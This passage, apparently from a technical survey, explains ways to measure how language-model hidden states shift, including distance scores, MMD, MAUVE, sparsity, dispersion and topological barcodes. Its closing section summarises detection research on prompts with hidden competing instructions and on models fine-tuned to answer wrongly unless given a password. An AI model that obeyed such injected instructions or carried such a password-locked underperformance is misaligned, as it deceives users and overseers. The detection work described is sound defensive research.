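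Inputs to text generators don't usually come with such labels. An alternative is to measure the distance to the nearest reference inputs, which requires no assumption about how those inputs are distributed but doesn't always work better. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with Mahalanobis distance on a summarization model. The nearest-neighbour method had a lower average AUROC on the encoder's hidden states (0.80 against 0.88) and a slightly higher one on the decoder's (0.88 against 0.86).

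### Averaging over tokens can hide a difference

Hofmann and colleagues identified another weakness, which affects any method that starts by averaging a text's hidden states. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens, with hidden states near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has two tokens with hidden states near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). All the averages lie near (0, 0), so no measure that uses only the averages can tell the two groups apart.

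AP-OOD replaces the plain average with many weighted ones. Each gives more weight to tokens that align with a learned vector, and the method compares it with the same average over the whole reference set. The score is the sum of the squared differences, measured along the learned vectors. If all tokens have equal weight and there are as many vectors as coordinates, the score reduces to squared Mahalanobis distance.

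Hofmann and colleagues repeated the BBC summarization experiment using four sets of unfamiliar texts. They set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar articles, then measured the share of unfamiliar texts it wrongly accepted. On average, this share was 39.69% for Mahalanobis distance, 27.84% for the best earlier method, and 4.67% for AP-OOD. The gain was largest on news from CNN and the Daily Mail, where the rate fell from 92.16% with Mahalanobis distance to 12.88% with AP-OOD.

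On translation, even the better version of AP-OOD still accepted 70.37% of unfamiliar texts, only slightly fewer than the 77.08% that perplexity accepted. The models were also small and specialised, although Hofmann and colleagues tried the method on a decoder-only model with 160 million parameters. For a large general-purpose model, it is unclear what the reference set should be, because developers often keep the training data secret, the data cover a huge range of texts, and training has several phases with different data.

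### Unfamiliar inputs that score as normal

A detector can also rank inputs backwards. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested distance scores on models of 360 million to 4 billion parameters. The reference set was ordinary messages, and the unfamiliar inputs were toxic messages, spam or jailbreaks. "Unfamiliar" here means different from the reference set, though the models may well have seen such texts in training.

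Some of the apparent success came from text length. One published score, adapted to work on inputs, separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530. Matching by length also changes which messages remain in the test, so length alone may not explain the fall. Still, the original figure overstated how well the score could recognise spam among messages of similar length.

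On hate speech data matched for length, Saghir summarized each text with nine features of the model's internal states, most of which described how the states changed between layers. A classifier trained on these features with labeled examples recognized hate speech with an AUROC of 0.644. The Mahalanobis distance on the same features had an AUROC of 0.444, so hateful messages tended to score as more normal than non-hateful ones.

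The explanation is that distance depends on a group's spread as well as its centre. For a group $G$ with centre $\nu$ and covariance $C$, the average squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}_G\big[d_M^2\big]=(\nu-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu)+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C),$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The first term measures how far the group's centre has moved, and the second measures its spread. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, the reference inputs have an average squared distance of 2, because each coordinate contributes 1. Now suppose a group of unfamiliar inputs all lie at (10, 0). Their centre has moved, but each has a squared distance of only 1. If the reference cloud is Gaussian, the AUROC is 0.39.

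The hateful messages followed this pattern. Their centre was further from the reference centre than that of ordinary messages, which added 0.38 to the average squared distance, but their tighter spread subtracted 2.08. When Saghir expanded the group to match the spread of ordinary messages, the AUROC rose to 0.545. Matching the spread of the spam messages in the same way lowered their AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636, because they were more spread out to begin with. The reversal also appeared in new tests on toxic comments (AUROC 0.467) and ironic tweets (0.435), but not clearly in any of ten other evaluations, so it seems to depend on the kind of text.

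A detector that ranks inputs correctly by how unfamiliar they are may still not pick out the ones a model handles badly. Darrin and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance to filter inputs to translation models, with a threshold that discarded 20% of familiar texts. The filter discarded 63% of texts from new domains, such as medicine and parliamentary debates, but the average quality of the remaining translations hardly changed. It went from 43.3 to 43.1 on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for word overlap with human translations. The models already translated these domains nearly as well as familiar text, which scored 46.9. Texts in the wrong language, such as Catalan given to a model that translates Spanish, scored only 18.3 without filtering. The filter discarded 60% of them, which raised the average to 20.6.

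### Fréchet distance and maximum mean discrepancy

To compare whole sets, researchers can fit a Gaussian to each one and compute the Fréchet distance between the two Gaussians. If the sets have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

$$d_F^2=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

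When the coordinates are uncorrelated, the squared Fréchet distance is the sum of the squared differences between the means and between the standard deviations. If only the second coordinate's variance changes, from 1 to 25, its standard deviation grows from 1 to 5 and the squared Fréchet distance is 16. The distance between the centres is still 0, so it would not show this change.

Unlike Mahalanobis distance, Fréchet distance doesn't divide by the variance. Moving the whole cloud by (10, 0) gives a squared Fréchet distance of 100, and moving it by (0, 5) gives 25, whereas Mahalanobis distance ranks the second move as larger. Because Fréchet distance fits a single Gaussian to each set, it is 0 for any two sets with the same mean and covariance, whatever their shapes.

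Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the Gaussian assumption. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two hidden states are. A common choice is $k(a,b)=\exp(-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is the average similarity within each set minus twice the average similarity between them:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\operatorname{avg}\,k(x,x')+\operatorname{avg}\,k(y,y')-2\operatorname{avg}\,k(x,y).$$

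For example, suppose the reference set has four inputs at −10 and four at 10 on the first coordinate, and the new set has one at −20, six at 0 and one at 20. The second coordinate is 0 for all of them. Both sets have mean 0 and variance 100 on the first coordinate, so their Fréchet distance is 0. With $\sigma=10$, the average similarity is 0.57 within the reference set, 0.64 within the new set and 0.53 between them, so the squared MMD is about 0.15. This result depends on $\sigma$. With $\sigma=1{,}000$, all the similarities would be close to 1 and the MMD would be close to 0.

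An MMD of 0.15 is hard to interpret on its own, because even two samples from the same source will differ somewhat. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) describes MMD as a test of the null hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution. A permutation test estimates how large the MMD would be if that were true. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes the procedure for text embeddings, which is to pool the two sets, split the pool at random into two new groups, recompute the MMD, and repeat the last two steps many times. If 19 of 999 random splits give an MMD at least as large as the one between the original sets, the p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.02.

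A low p-value is evidence that the sets differ, but with enough inputs even a trivial difference will produce one. The test also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. Real traffic can violate this assumption because heavy users often send the same template many times. Two hundred near-copies from one person are much weaker evidence of a general shift than prompts from 200 people.

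Unequal sample sizes also require care. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) compares the hidden states of a prompt's tokens with those of the response, which may differ greatly in number. Its statistic counts how many prompt tokens have another prompt token as their nearest neighbour in the pooled set. With 100 prompt tokens and 20 response tokens, about 83% of the prompt tokens (99/119) would have one by chance, so only a higher share suggests that the two sets have separated. The method was competitive with kernel-based tests at detecting hallucinations and machine-written text.

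### Classifiers and MAUVE

A classifier provides a two-sample test that is easy to interpret. Researchers label each hidden state by the set it came from, train a classifier on part of the data and test it on the rest. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the classifier should be right about half the time. Suppose it correctly labels 228 of 400 held-out inputs, 200 from each set. That is 57%, and the standard error for guessing is 2.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Held-out data are essential because even a linear classifier can usually separate two arbitrary groups perfectly when the hidden states have more coordinates than there are training inputs.

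The weakness of this test is that a classifier can use any difference between the sets, including text length. The test can also measure the size of the difference poorly. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier to separate BBC articles from general web pages, then used it to score other texts. It recognised CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.828 for relative Mahalanobis distance. But it gave other news and casual dialogues largely overlapping scores. Relative Mahalanobis distance placed other news between the BBC articles and the dialogues, which makes it more useful for measuring the size of a shift.

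MAUVE, the score that Seegmiller and Preum used for shifts over time, compares how two sets are distributed over clusters. It groups the pooled embeddings into clusters and calculates the share of each set that falls into each cluster, giving two lists of proportions, $P$ and $Q$. It then mixes them in varying amounts, $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$, and plots the points

$$\Big(e^{-c\,\text{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\;e^{-c\,\text{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\Big)\quad\text{for }0<\lambda<1.$$

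KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the mixture approximates each list, and $c$ is a scaling constant, commonly set to 5. The score is the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for sets with almost no clusters in common.

Suppose there are two clusters, and 80% of the old prompts fall into the first but 80% of the new ones fall into the second. An equal mixture of the two sets has 50% in each cluster. Each set's divergence from the mixture is 0.193, and with $c=5$ the curve passes through (0.38, 0.38). With $c=1$ it would pass through (0.82, 0.82), so scores are comparable only if they use the same $c$. Movement within a cluster doesn't affect the MAUVE score, and neither does the distance between clusters once they are fixed.

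### How much do real prompts shift?

For LENS, their study of real prompts, Seegmiller and Preum kept about 479,000 English prompts and their replies from WildChat, the collection of a million queries described earlier. They divided these by time, user group and location. They grouped users by how early they joined and how often they sent prompts, and the nine locations included California, Paris and Tokyo.

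Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 27 training sets, producing 81 models. They tested these in 192 settings in which a model's training prompts differed from its test prompts. In each setting, GPT-4o compared the model's replies to 100 prompts to those of another model with the same base, whose training data included prompts like those in the test. The table gives the averages over the three base models.

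| What differs | Settings | MAUVE | Losses | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Nothing (random samples) | 72 pairs | 0.96 | – | – | – |

The average loss rate was 73%, meaning that the judge preferred the better-matched model's reply 73% of the time. This is different from a 73% fall in accuracy, because a model could lose nearly every comparison by a small margin and still answer most prompts well.

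Seegmiller and Preum computed MAUVE and the Δ-score from each model's own final-layer hidden states, averaged over the tokens of a prompt. The Δ-score estimates how well the training prompts represent the new ones. They also computed BLEU, which uses only the overlap in short sequences of words. All three measures ranked location as the largest shift, followed by time and then user group, so hidden states added nothing to this broad ranking beyond what word overlap showed. Perplexity under the fine-tuned model stayed closer to its value for random samples.

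The very low MAUVE score for location may partly reflect a difference in language. The researchers filtered for English, but one of their example prompts from Paris is in French.

Shift and loss rose together as the time between the training and test prompts increased. Seegmiller and Preum say the two were also "frequently correlated" between user groups and locations, but they give no correlation coefficient for time, user group or location. The clearest example is the model trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California. The two sets of prompts were unusually similar for different locations, with a MAUVE score of 0.54, and the model lost 77% of comparisons instead of the usual 88%.

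The average score for shifts over time is also 0.54, but the loss rate there was only 44%. Part of the reason may be the better-matched model used for comparison. For a test on month 7, that model trained on prompts from months 0 to 7, so only about an eighth of its data came from the test month. For user groups and locations, all of its data came from the group or location being tested, which gave it a bigger advantage. A MAUVE score from one kind of shift therefore can't be used to predict the loss rate under another.

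## Spread, dimension and sparsity of hidden states

The measures described so far compare hidden states with a counterpart or a reference set. Researchers can also summarise the shape of the hidden states in a single number, such as their spread, and check whether it changes when the inputs do. Some of these numbers describe the hidden states of many inputs together. Others describe one hidden state, so a monitoring system could compute them for each prompt as it arrives.

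### Numbers that describe a cloud

Dispersion is the average cosine distance between all pairs of hidden states in a cloud. For the three hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the pairwise distances are 1, 0.29 and 0.29, so the dispersion is 0.53. Unlike cosine shift, dispersion stays the same if training rotates the whole cloud.

Effective rank estimates how many directions a cloud makes substantial use of. The first step is to find the perpendicular directions along which the centred cloud varies most. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along direction $i$, then

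$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

A two-coordinate cloud with equal variances has an effective rank of 2. With variances of 100 and 1, the effective rank is 1.06, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction. Some versions use shares of the standard deviation instead, which gives 1.36. Values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same formula.

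Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the cloud, even if the cloud is curved. Points spread evenly around a circle have an effective rank of 2, but a single angle locates each of them, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. One way to estimate intrinsic dimension is to count a point's neighbours as the radius around it grows. Doubling a small radius roughly doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface.

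### Numbers that describe one hidden state

A hidden state is sparse if a few of its coordinates are much larger than the rest. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, mainly use Top-k energy, the share of a hidden state's squared length that comes from its largest coordinates:

$$\text{Top-}k\text{ energy}=\frac{\sum_{i\in T_k}h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}h_i^2},$$

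where $T_k$ contains the largest $k$% of the $d$ coordinates, ignoring their signs. With ten coordinates, Top-10% energy depends on the single largest one. A vector with one 3 and nine 1s scores 9/18, or 50%. A vector with one 9 and nine 1s scores 81/90, or 90%.

Hoyer sparsity compares the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, $\|h\|_1$, with the vector's length, $\|h\|_2$:

$$\text{Hoyer}=\frac{\sqrt d-\|h\|_1/\|h\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}.$$

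It is 0 if all coordinates have the same size and 1 if only one of them is non-zero.

Jin and colleagues also report an "effective rank", but they compute it for a single vector. They replace the shares of variance in the formula above with each coordinate's share of the vector's squared length, then divide the result by $d$. A low value means the hidden state is sparse, but does not indicate how many directions a cloud of hidden states spreads across.

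| Measure | Describes | One 3 and nine 1s | One 9 and nine 1s | Does rotating all hidden states change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-10% energy | One vector | 50% | 90% | Yes |
| Hoyer sparsity | One vector | 0.15 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Effective rank, one-vector version | One vector | 0.60 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Effective rank, usual version | Cloud | – | – | No |
| Dispersion | Cloud | – | – | No |
| Intrinsic dimension | Cloud | – | – | No |

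The sparsity measures depend on the choice of axes. The vector with one 3 and nine 1s has length $\sqrt{18}$. One rotation of the axes would give it a single non-zero coordinate of $\sqrt{18}$ and a Top-10% energy of 100%. Another would give it ten equal coordinates and a Top-10% energy of 10%. Applying either rotation to every hidden state would leave all the distances and angles between them unchanged.

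This matters less when researchers compare different inputs to the same model, because the axes stay fixed. When they compare two models, or one model before and after training, a rotation could look like a change in sparsity.

### Harder inputs and sparser hidden states

Jin and colleagues tested whether hidden states become sparser as tasks get harder. They measured the last token's final-layer hidden state in models with 1 billion to about 70 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

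The first test used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty. In Qwen2.5-7B, hidden states were sparser at harder levels, and the correlation between level and each of three sparsity measures was above 0.89 in absolute value. But these correlations use only the average for each level, and averaging removes most of the variation between problems. With only five points, a correlation of 0.89 has a p-value of about 0.04.

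Jin and colleagues then used 10,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, which gives each problem its own difficulty score. The p-values for Qwen2.5-7B were below $10^{-117}$, but with 10,000 problems a correlation of only about 0.23 is enough to produce a p-value that small. In two smaller models, they report correlations between difficulty and Top-10% energy of 0.13 (3 billion parameters) and 0.27 (1.5 billion), so difficulty accounts for roughly 2% and 7% of the variation in sparsity.

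A correlation of 0.23 is of little use for judging single problems. If sparsity and difficulty were jointly normally distributed, the harder of two random problems would have the sparser hidden state 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is noisy on individual examples. The correlation also depends on the layer. At layer 8 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was −0.09, so harder problems tended to have slightly less sparse hidden states.

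Three other tests made a task harder in different ways:

- **More answer options.** The MMLU-Pro benchmark has questions with ten options. Adding five or ten plausible wrong ones made the hidden states of Qwen2.5-3B sparser in nearly all of its 14 subjects.
- **Conflicting context.** Some prompts contained a false statement, such as that an equation shows the equality of "9" expressions instead of two. Top-10% energy in Qwen2.5-3B was about 5 percentage points higher than with the true statement. Models of 32 to about 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern.
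- **Longer context.** Lengthening the background text from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens made the final layers sparser but hardly affected the middle ones.

Difficulty and distribution shift are different. A competition problem can be hard even if the training data contained thousands like it, and a request in an unusual format can be easy. The March 2026 abstract of *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* equated the two. The September version refers to difficulty and uses shift only as a proxy for it in a controlled setting, although the title still mentions shift.

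In that setting, Jin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial network of facts, some of which follow from others by rules. After 2,500 training steps, the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, was right on 81% of memorised facts, 63% of a medium set of unseen facts and 38% of a hard set. Top-5% energy on the three sets was 29.6%, 29.8% and 30.1%. This order fits the theory, but the differences are tiny, and the smaller models showed no consistent order. Hard-set questions also often had several valid answers, so they were ambiguous as well as unfamiliar.

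Sparsity on the training examples, measured by top-5% energy, rose from about 27.5% before training to a peak of 31.8% after 1,300 steps, then fell to 27.8% after 5,000. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model first relies on a few strong features and later spreads familiar information over many coordinates. Top-5% energy would barely distinguish the untrained model from the final one, which was correct about 75% of the time.

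They also offer a mathematical explanation, but it doesn't fit this experiment well. Their proof attributes the early rise in sparsity to weight decay (a penalty that shrinks a model's weights during training), which the experiment did not use.

One application of sparsity is choosing worked examples of similar difficulty for a prompt. With examples chosen this way, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6% of MATH-500, compared with 75.2% when an existing method chose them. The gain is seven problems out of 500, which could easily be chance.

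### Dispersion and correct answers

In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) grouped 100,000 text segments by perplexity and computed the dispersion, or spread, of each group's final-layer hidden states. The hidden states were more dispersed for texts that the model predicted well. This pattern held for models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on encyclopedia articles, news and medical papers. It also held for three Llama models when dispersion was replaced with the Vendi score, which applies the entropy formula for effective rank to a table of similarities between texts.

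Li and colleagues then tested whether dispersion is related to correct answers. They sorted benchmark questions by whether a model had answered them correctly, then drew sets of 100 questions with a chosen share of correct answers, from 0% to 100%. They started with MMLU and ARC-Challenge (school science questions), then repeated the test on HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), QuAIL (reading comprehension) and IFEval (following instructions about the form of a reply).

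| Benchmark | Dispersion in 8B model, all answers wrong | Dispersion in 8B model, all answers right | Increase in 8B model | Increase in 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.080 | 0.140 | 74% | 37% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.079 | 0.118 | 48% | 50% |
| HellaSwag | 0.051 | 0.075 | 46% | 16% |
| QuAIL | 0.066 | 0.089 | 36% | 3% |
| IFEval | 0.693 | 0.711 | 3% | 3% |

Dispersion was higher for correctly answered questions on every benchmark, although on IFEval the changes were small and uneven. On MMLU it rose at each step as the share of correct answers grew. That smooth rise adds little evidence beyond the difference between the two groups. If a share $f$ of the questions have correct answers, the dispersion of the mixed set is approximately

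$$D(f)\approx f^2D_{\text{right}}+(1-f)^2D_{\text{wrong}}+2f(1-f)D_{\text{between}},$$

where $D_{\text{between}}$ is the average distance between a correctly answered question and an incorrectly answered one. For the 8B model on MMLU, the dispersion of the half-and-half set (0.119) implies that $D_{\text{between}}$ is about 0.127. The formula then predicts 0.098 for 20% correct and 0.133 for 80% correct. The measured values were 0.098 and 0.134. The finding is therefore a single difference per model and benchmark: correctly answered questions have more varied hidden states.

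Li and colleagues suggest sorting unlabelled questions by dispersion to find the ones a model is likely to get wrong. Dispersion is measured across a group of questions, so users would first have to group them, for example by topic. Topic could also explain the result, because the experiment did not match the correctly and incorrectly answered questions by topic. If a model's mistakes are concentrated in a few topics, the questions it gets wrong will resemble one another more than the ones it gets right.

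They also tried to estimate accuracy from dispersion. They fitted a curve to 20% of MMLU with known answers, chose the type of curve using another 10%, and applied it to the rest. The estimates were off by 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points on average. Using the model's accuracy on the first 20% as the estimate would probably do at least as well, because that is about 2,800 questions, and accuracy on a random sample of that size is typically within about 1 point of accuracy on the remainder. Dispersion would be more useful if the same curve worked on a new benchmark, but this test used only MMLU.

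To test for a causal effect, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) with an added objective that pushed hidden states apart. In their best setting, perplexity after 1,000 steps fell slightly, from 83.0 to 82.0. An objective that pulled hidden states together raised it to 101.7. Extreme crowding therefore seems harmful, at least early in training. The evidence that more dispersion helps is weaker, because the researchers tuned the strength of the dispersing objective on validation data and could choose a strength low enough to do little damage.

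### Do the two findings agree?

Jin and colleagues found sparser hidden states on harder tasks, and Li and colleagues found less dispersed hidden states on questions that models got wrong. These results are compatible, but neither implies the other. For example, if ten inputs each have a hidden state with one 9 and nine 1s, every state has a Top-10% energy of 90%. The dispersion is 0 if the 9 is always in the same coordinate, but 0.71 if it is in a different coordinate for each input.

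The findings would be consistent with each other if all inputs shared the same few large coordinates. Suppose a hidden state has ten coordinates, where the first is 3 for every input and each of the other nine is 1 or −1 at random. Top-10% energy is then 50%, and dispersion averages 0.5. If the nine varying coordinates shrink to a third of their size, Top-10% energy rises to 90% and dispersion falls to 0.1. On this account, a hard question does not change the shared part of the hidden state but weakens the part specific to the question.

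Some evidence supports this. On DeepMath, the sum of the coordinates' absolute values tended to fall as problems got harder, with a correlation of −0.38 in the 1.5B model and −0.08 in the 3B model. This suggests the smaller coordinates shrank, since growth in the large ones alone would have raised the sum. In the 8B model on MMLU, a dispersion of 0.08 to 0.14 means an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.92, so the hidden states share a large component. However, the two studies mainly used different models, and neither measured both sparsity and dispersion on the same inputs.

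### Length, format and confidence

Prompt length could explain part of the link between difficulty and sparsity. Adding answer options or background text makes a prompt both longer and harder, and harder mathematics problems may also be longer. Separating length from difficulty would require a matched control, such as an easy prompt lengthened by the same amount with random text. Length can't explain the effect of conflicting context, because replacing "two" with "9" hardly changes the prompt's length.

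Format may matter more. In another test, Jin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B what colour mangoes are on the inside, after various opening texts. Top-10% energy was 67.2% after a true sentence about bananas, 69.4% after a false one, and 82.0% after the single word "Promotion". Relative to the true sentence, the irrelevant word had about seven times the effect of the false one, even though it made the prompt shorter and gave the model no misleading information. Jin and colleagues attribute this to a more extreme distribution shift. They may be right, but the result also means that a sharp rise in sparsity may indicate an odd format instead of a hard question.

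Li and colleagues used only 512-token segments in their perplexity experiment, which avoided the problem of length. They did not match correctly and incorrectly answered questions by length, so length may have affected that comparison.

Another possible explanation is that dispersion indirectly measures the model's confidence in its answer. The next-token scores come from the final hidden state, so confident answers of A, B, C and D on a multiple-choice test require different hidden states, while those for uncertain answers may all lie close together. Li and colleagues argue against this explanation because the perplexity of the questions barely varied with the share of correct answers (4.42 to 4.53 for the 8B model on MMLU). But that perplexity measures how predictable a question's wording is, so the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer would be a better comparison.

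The form of the answer may also explain why dispersion varies so much between benchmarks. Replies to IFEval can begin with almost any word, whereas a multiple-choice answer usually begins with one of a few letters. The 8B model's dispersion was 0.69 on IFEval prompts it got wrong, about five times its dispersion on MMLU questions it got right. If a company's traffic moved from multiple-choice questions to writing tasks, dispersion could therefore rise sharply even as the share of correct answers fell.

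## Topological measures: clusters and loops in activation space

Topology is the study of features that survive stretching and bending, such as how many separate pieces a shape has and whether it has holes. For example, a ring has a hole that a filled disc lacks, even if both have the same centre and spread. Persistent homology finds such features in a cloud of points, so it can reveal changes in hidden states that do not affect averages, variances or dispersion.

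### From distances to a barcode

Persistent homology uses only the distances between points. It first joins every pair of points whose distance is at most some threshold, and fills in the triangle between any three points that are all joined to each other. The resulting shape is the Vietoris–Rips complex at that threshold. Raising the threshold from zero gives a filtration, which is a sequence of shapes that each contain the one before.

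At a threshold of zero, every point is its own cluster, and clusters merge as the threshold rises. A loop appears when joined points form a closed chain around a gap, and disappears when triangles fill the gap. A barcode shows each cluster or loop as a bar that runs from the threshold at which it appears (its birth) to the threshold at which it disappears (its death). Bars for clusters are called 0-bars, and bars for loops are called 1-bars.

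Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 remain separate clusters until the threshold reaches 1. All four sides then appear, joining the points into one cluster and forming a loop. At $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, the diagonals appear and triangles fill the loop. In a rectangle with sides 1 and 0.2, the short sides appear at 0.2, leaving two clusters. The long sides close the loop at 1, but the diagonals are only about 1.02 long, so the loop fills almost at once.

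| | 0-bars end at | 1-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Square with sides of 1 | 1, 1 and 1 | 1 to 1.41 |
| Rectangle with sides of 1 and 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 and 1 | 1 to 1.02 |

Each shape also has one 0-bar that never ends, because one cluster always remains. *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (Datta, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) explains that very short bars may count as noise. By that standard, the square has a loop, but the rectangle's loop may be noise.

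### Distances between barcodes

To compare two barcodes, researchers pair up their bars and ask how far each bar must change to become its partner. The cost $c$ of a pair is the difference between the births or between the deaths, whichever is larger. A bar can also go without a partner, at a cost of half its length. The bottleneck distance is the largest single cost under the best pairing, and the Wasserstein distance combines all the costs:

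$$d_B=\min_{\text{pairings}}\;\max_i\,c_i,\qquad W_p=\min_{\text{pairings}}\Big(\sum_i c_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Turning the square's loop into the rectangle's requires a change of 0.39. Leaving both unmatched requires smaller changes, of 0.21 and 0.01, so the bottleneck distance between the 1-bars is 0.21 and the Wasserstein distance with $p=1$ is 0.22. For the 0-bars, the bottleneck distance is 0.5 and the Wasserstein distance is 1.2. The Wasserstein distance is larger because it sums the changes across all bars.

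If no point moves by more than $\delta$, no distance between two points changes by more than $2\delta$, and neither does any birth or death. Adding a point can have a much larger effect. A fifth point at the centre of the square is 0.71 from each corner, so each side forms a filled triangle with the centre as soon as it appears at 1, and the loop never exists.

### What a barcode shows and what it ignores

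Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, constructs a ring and a filled disc with the same mean, covariance and fourth-order moments (averages of products of four coordinates), so the Fréchet distance between them is 0. With 1,200 points from each, the longest 1-bar was 0.455 for the ring and 0.118 for the disc.

A barcode depends only on the distances between points in one cloud, so rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole cloud doesn't change it. Doubling every hidden state doubles the length of every bar. A barcode is also an unpaired measure, so it stays the same if two prompts swap hidden states.

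In the earlier example, with A and B at (±10, 0) and C and D at (0, ±1), the 0-bars end at 2, 10.05 and 10.05. After the collapse that makes C and D identical, they end at 0, 10 and 10. The average of these values falls by 9.5%, whereas CKA fell by only 0.005%. No loop forms before or after the collapse, because C and D are already joined when the other sides appear, so triangles fill the shape immediately.

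### Versions for paired hidden states

Representation topology divergence (RTD) was designed for two sets of hidden states from the same inputs. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, describe a fast version, RTD-lite, that considers only clusters. It uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the points. The lengths of these links are exactly the deaths of the 0-bars. If $w$ and $\tilde w$ are the tables of distances before and after a change, then

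$$\text{RTD-lite}(w,\tilde w)=\text{MST}(w)-\text{MST}(\min(w,\tilde w)),$$

where MST is the total length of the tree and the minimum takes the smaller of the two distances for each pair of inputs.

Suppose four prompts lie on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, and training makes the second and third swap places. The barcode doesn't change, since its finite 0-bars still end at 1, 1 and 9. The tree for $w$ has length 11. In the table of minimum distances, three links of length 1 connect all four prompts, so RTD-lite is 11 − 3 = 8.

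The direction of the comparison can matter a lot. When C and D collapse together, no distance grows, so the minimum is $\tilde w$. RTD-lite is then 2.1 from before to after but 0 from after to before. Researchers usually average the two directions. Wang and Hu instead compare the tree for the minimum distances with the tree for the maximum distances, which gives one symmetric value, SRTD-lite.

RTD scores also have no upper limit and depend on the number of inputs and the scale of the hidden states. Wang and Hu's second measure, normalized topological similarity (NTS), avoids this by taking every link that appears in either tree and computing the rank correlation between the links' lengths before and after. In the swap example, the shortest links become the longest and vice versa, so the score is −1, the lowest possible.

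In a test on artificial data, Wang and Hu compared a single cluster of 300 points with versions split into 2 to 12 clusters. SRTD and NTS showed a growing difference as the number of clusters rose. CKA barely changed, and RTD-lite moved in the wrong direction.

They also compared 17 language models on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, using the last token's hidden state at layer 6. CKA was above 0.8 for most pairs of models outside the Llama family, even unrelated ones, while NTS scores were more spread out. For a model that DeepSeek distilled from a Qwen model, CKA with the Qwen family was low but NTS was high. This suggests distillation changed the overall geometry while largely preserving the order in which inputs join into clusters. However, Wang and Hu chose layer 6 because it distinguished models best, and they standardised each coordinate before computing NTS, which may explain part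 of its advantage.

Evidence linking these divergences to behaviour is limited. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) describes an experiment in which RTD between trained networks correlated well with how often their predictions disagreed, but adds that the relationship needs more experiments. Disagreement is also different from failure, because either network could be right.

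### Barcodes of adversarial inputs

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) studied six instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. They compared ordinary prompts with prompts whose reference text contained a hidden instruction competing with the user's request. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned two models to answer some questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password.

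For each kind of input and each of five layers, they drew 64 samples of 4,096 last-token hidden states. They computed a barcode for each sample and reduced it to 41 numbers. These include the number of bars, the averages and quartiles of the bars' births, deaths and lengths, and persistence entropy, which applies the entropy formula from effective rank to each bar's share of the total length.

A simple classifier trained on these summaries distinguished ordinary from adversarial samples perfectly in every model and layer. In all six models, the 0-bars of adversarial samples ended later on average, so neighbouring hidden states were further apart. Adversarial samples also tended to have fewer loops, which appeared later and lasted longer. At layer 16 of Mistral 7B, for example, they had about 155 fewer loops on average than ordinary samples. Fay and colleagues call this pattern "topological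 compression", although the adversarial clouds are more spread out.

Enlarging the whole cloud would delay every birth and death and lengthen every bar, but it would not change the number of loops, so it can't be the full explanation. The pattern also had exceptions. In the smallest model, adversarial samples had more loops at the last layer, and in the largest model the difference had no consistent direction. In the password experiment on Mistral 7B, loops appeared later without the password at layers 1 and 8, but earlier from layer 16 onwards.

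Hidden instructions also change a prompt's length and topic. Isolating the effect of the attack would require a matched control, such as a harmless passage of the same length in the same position.

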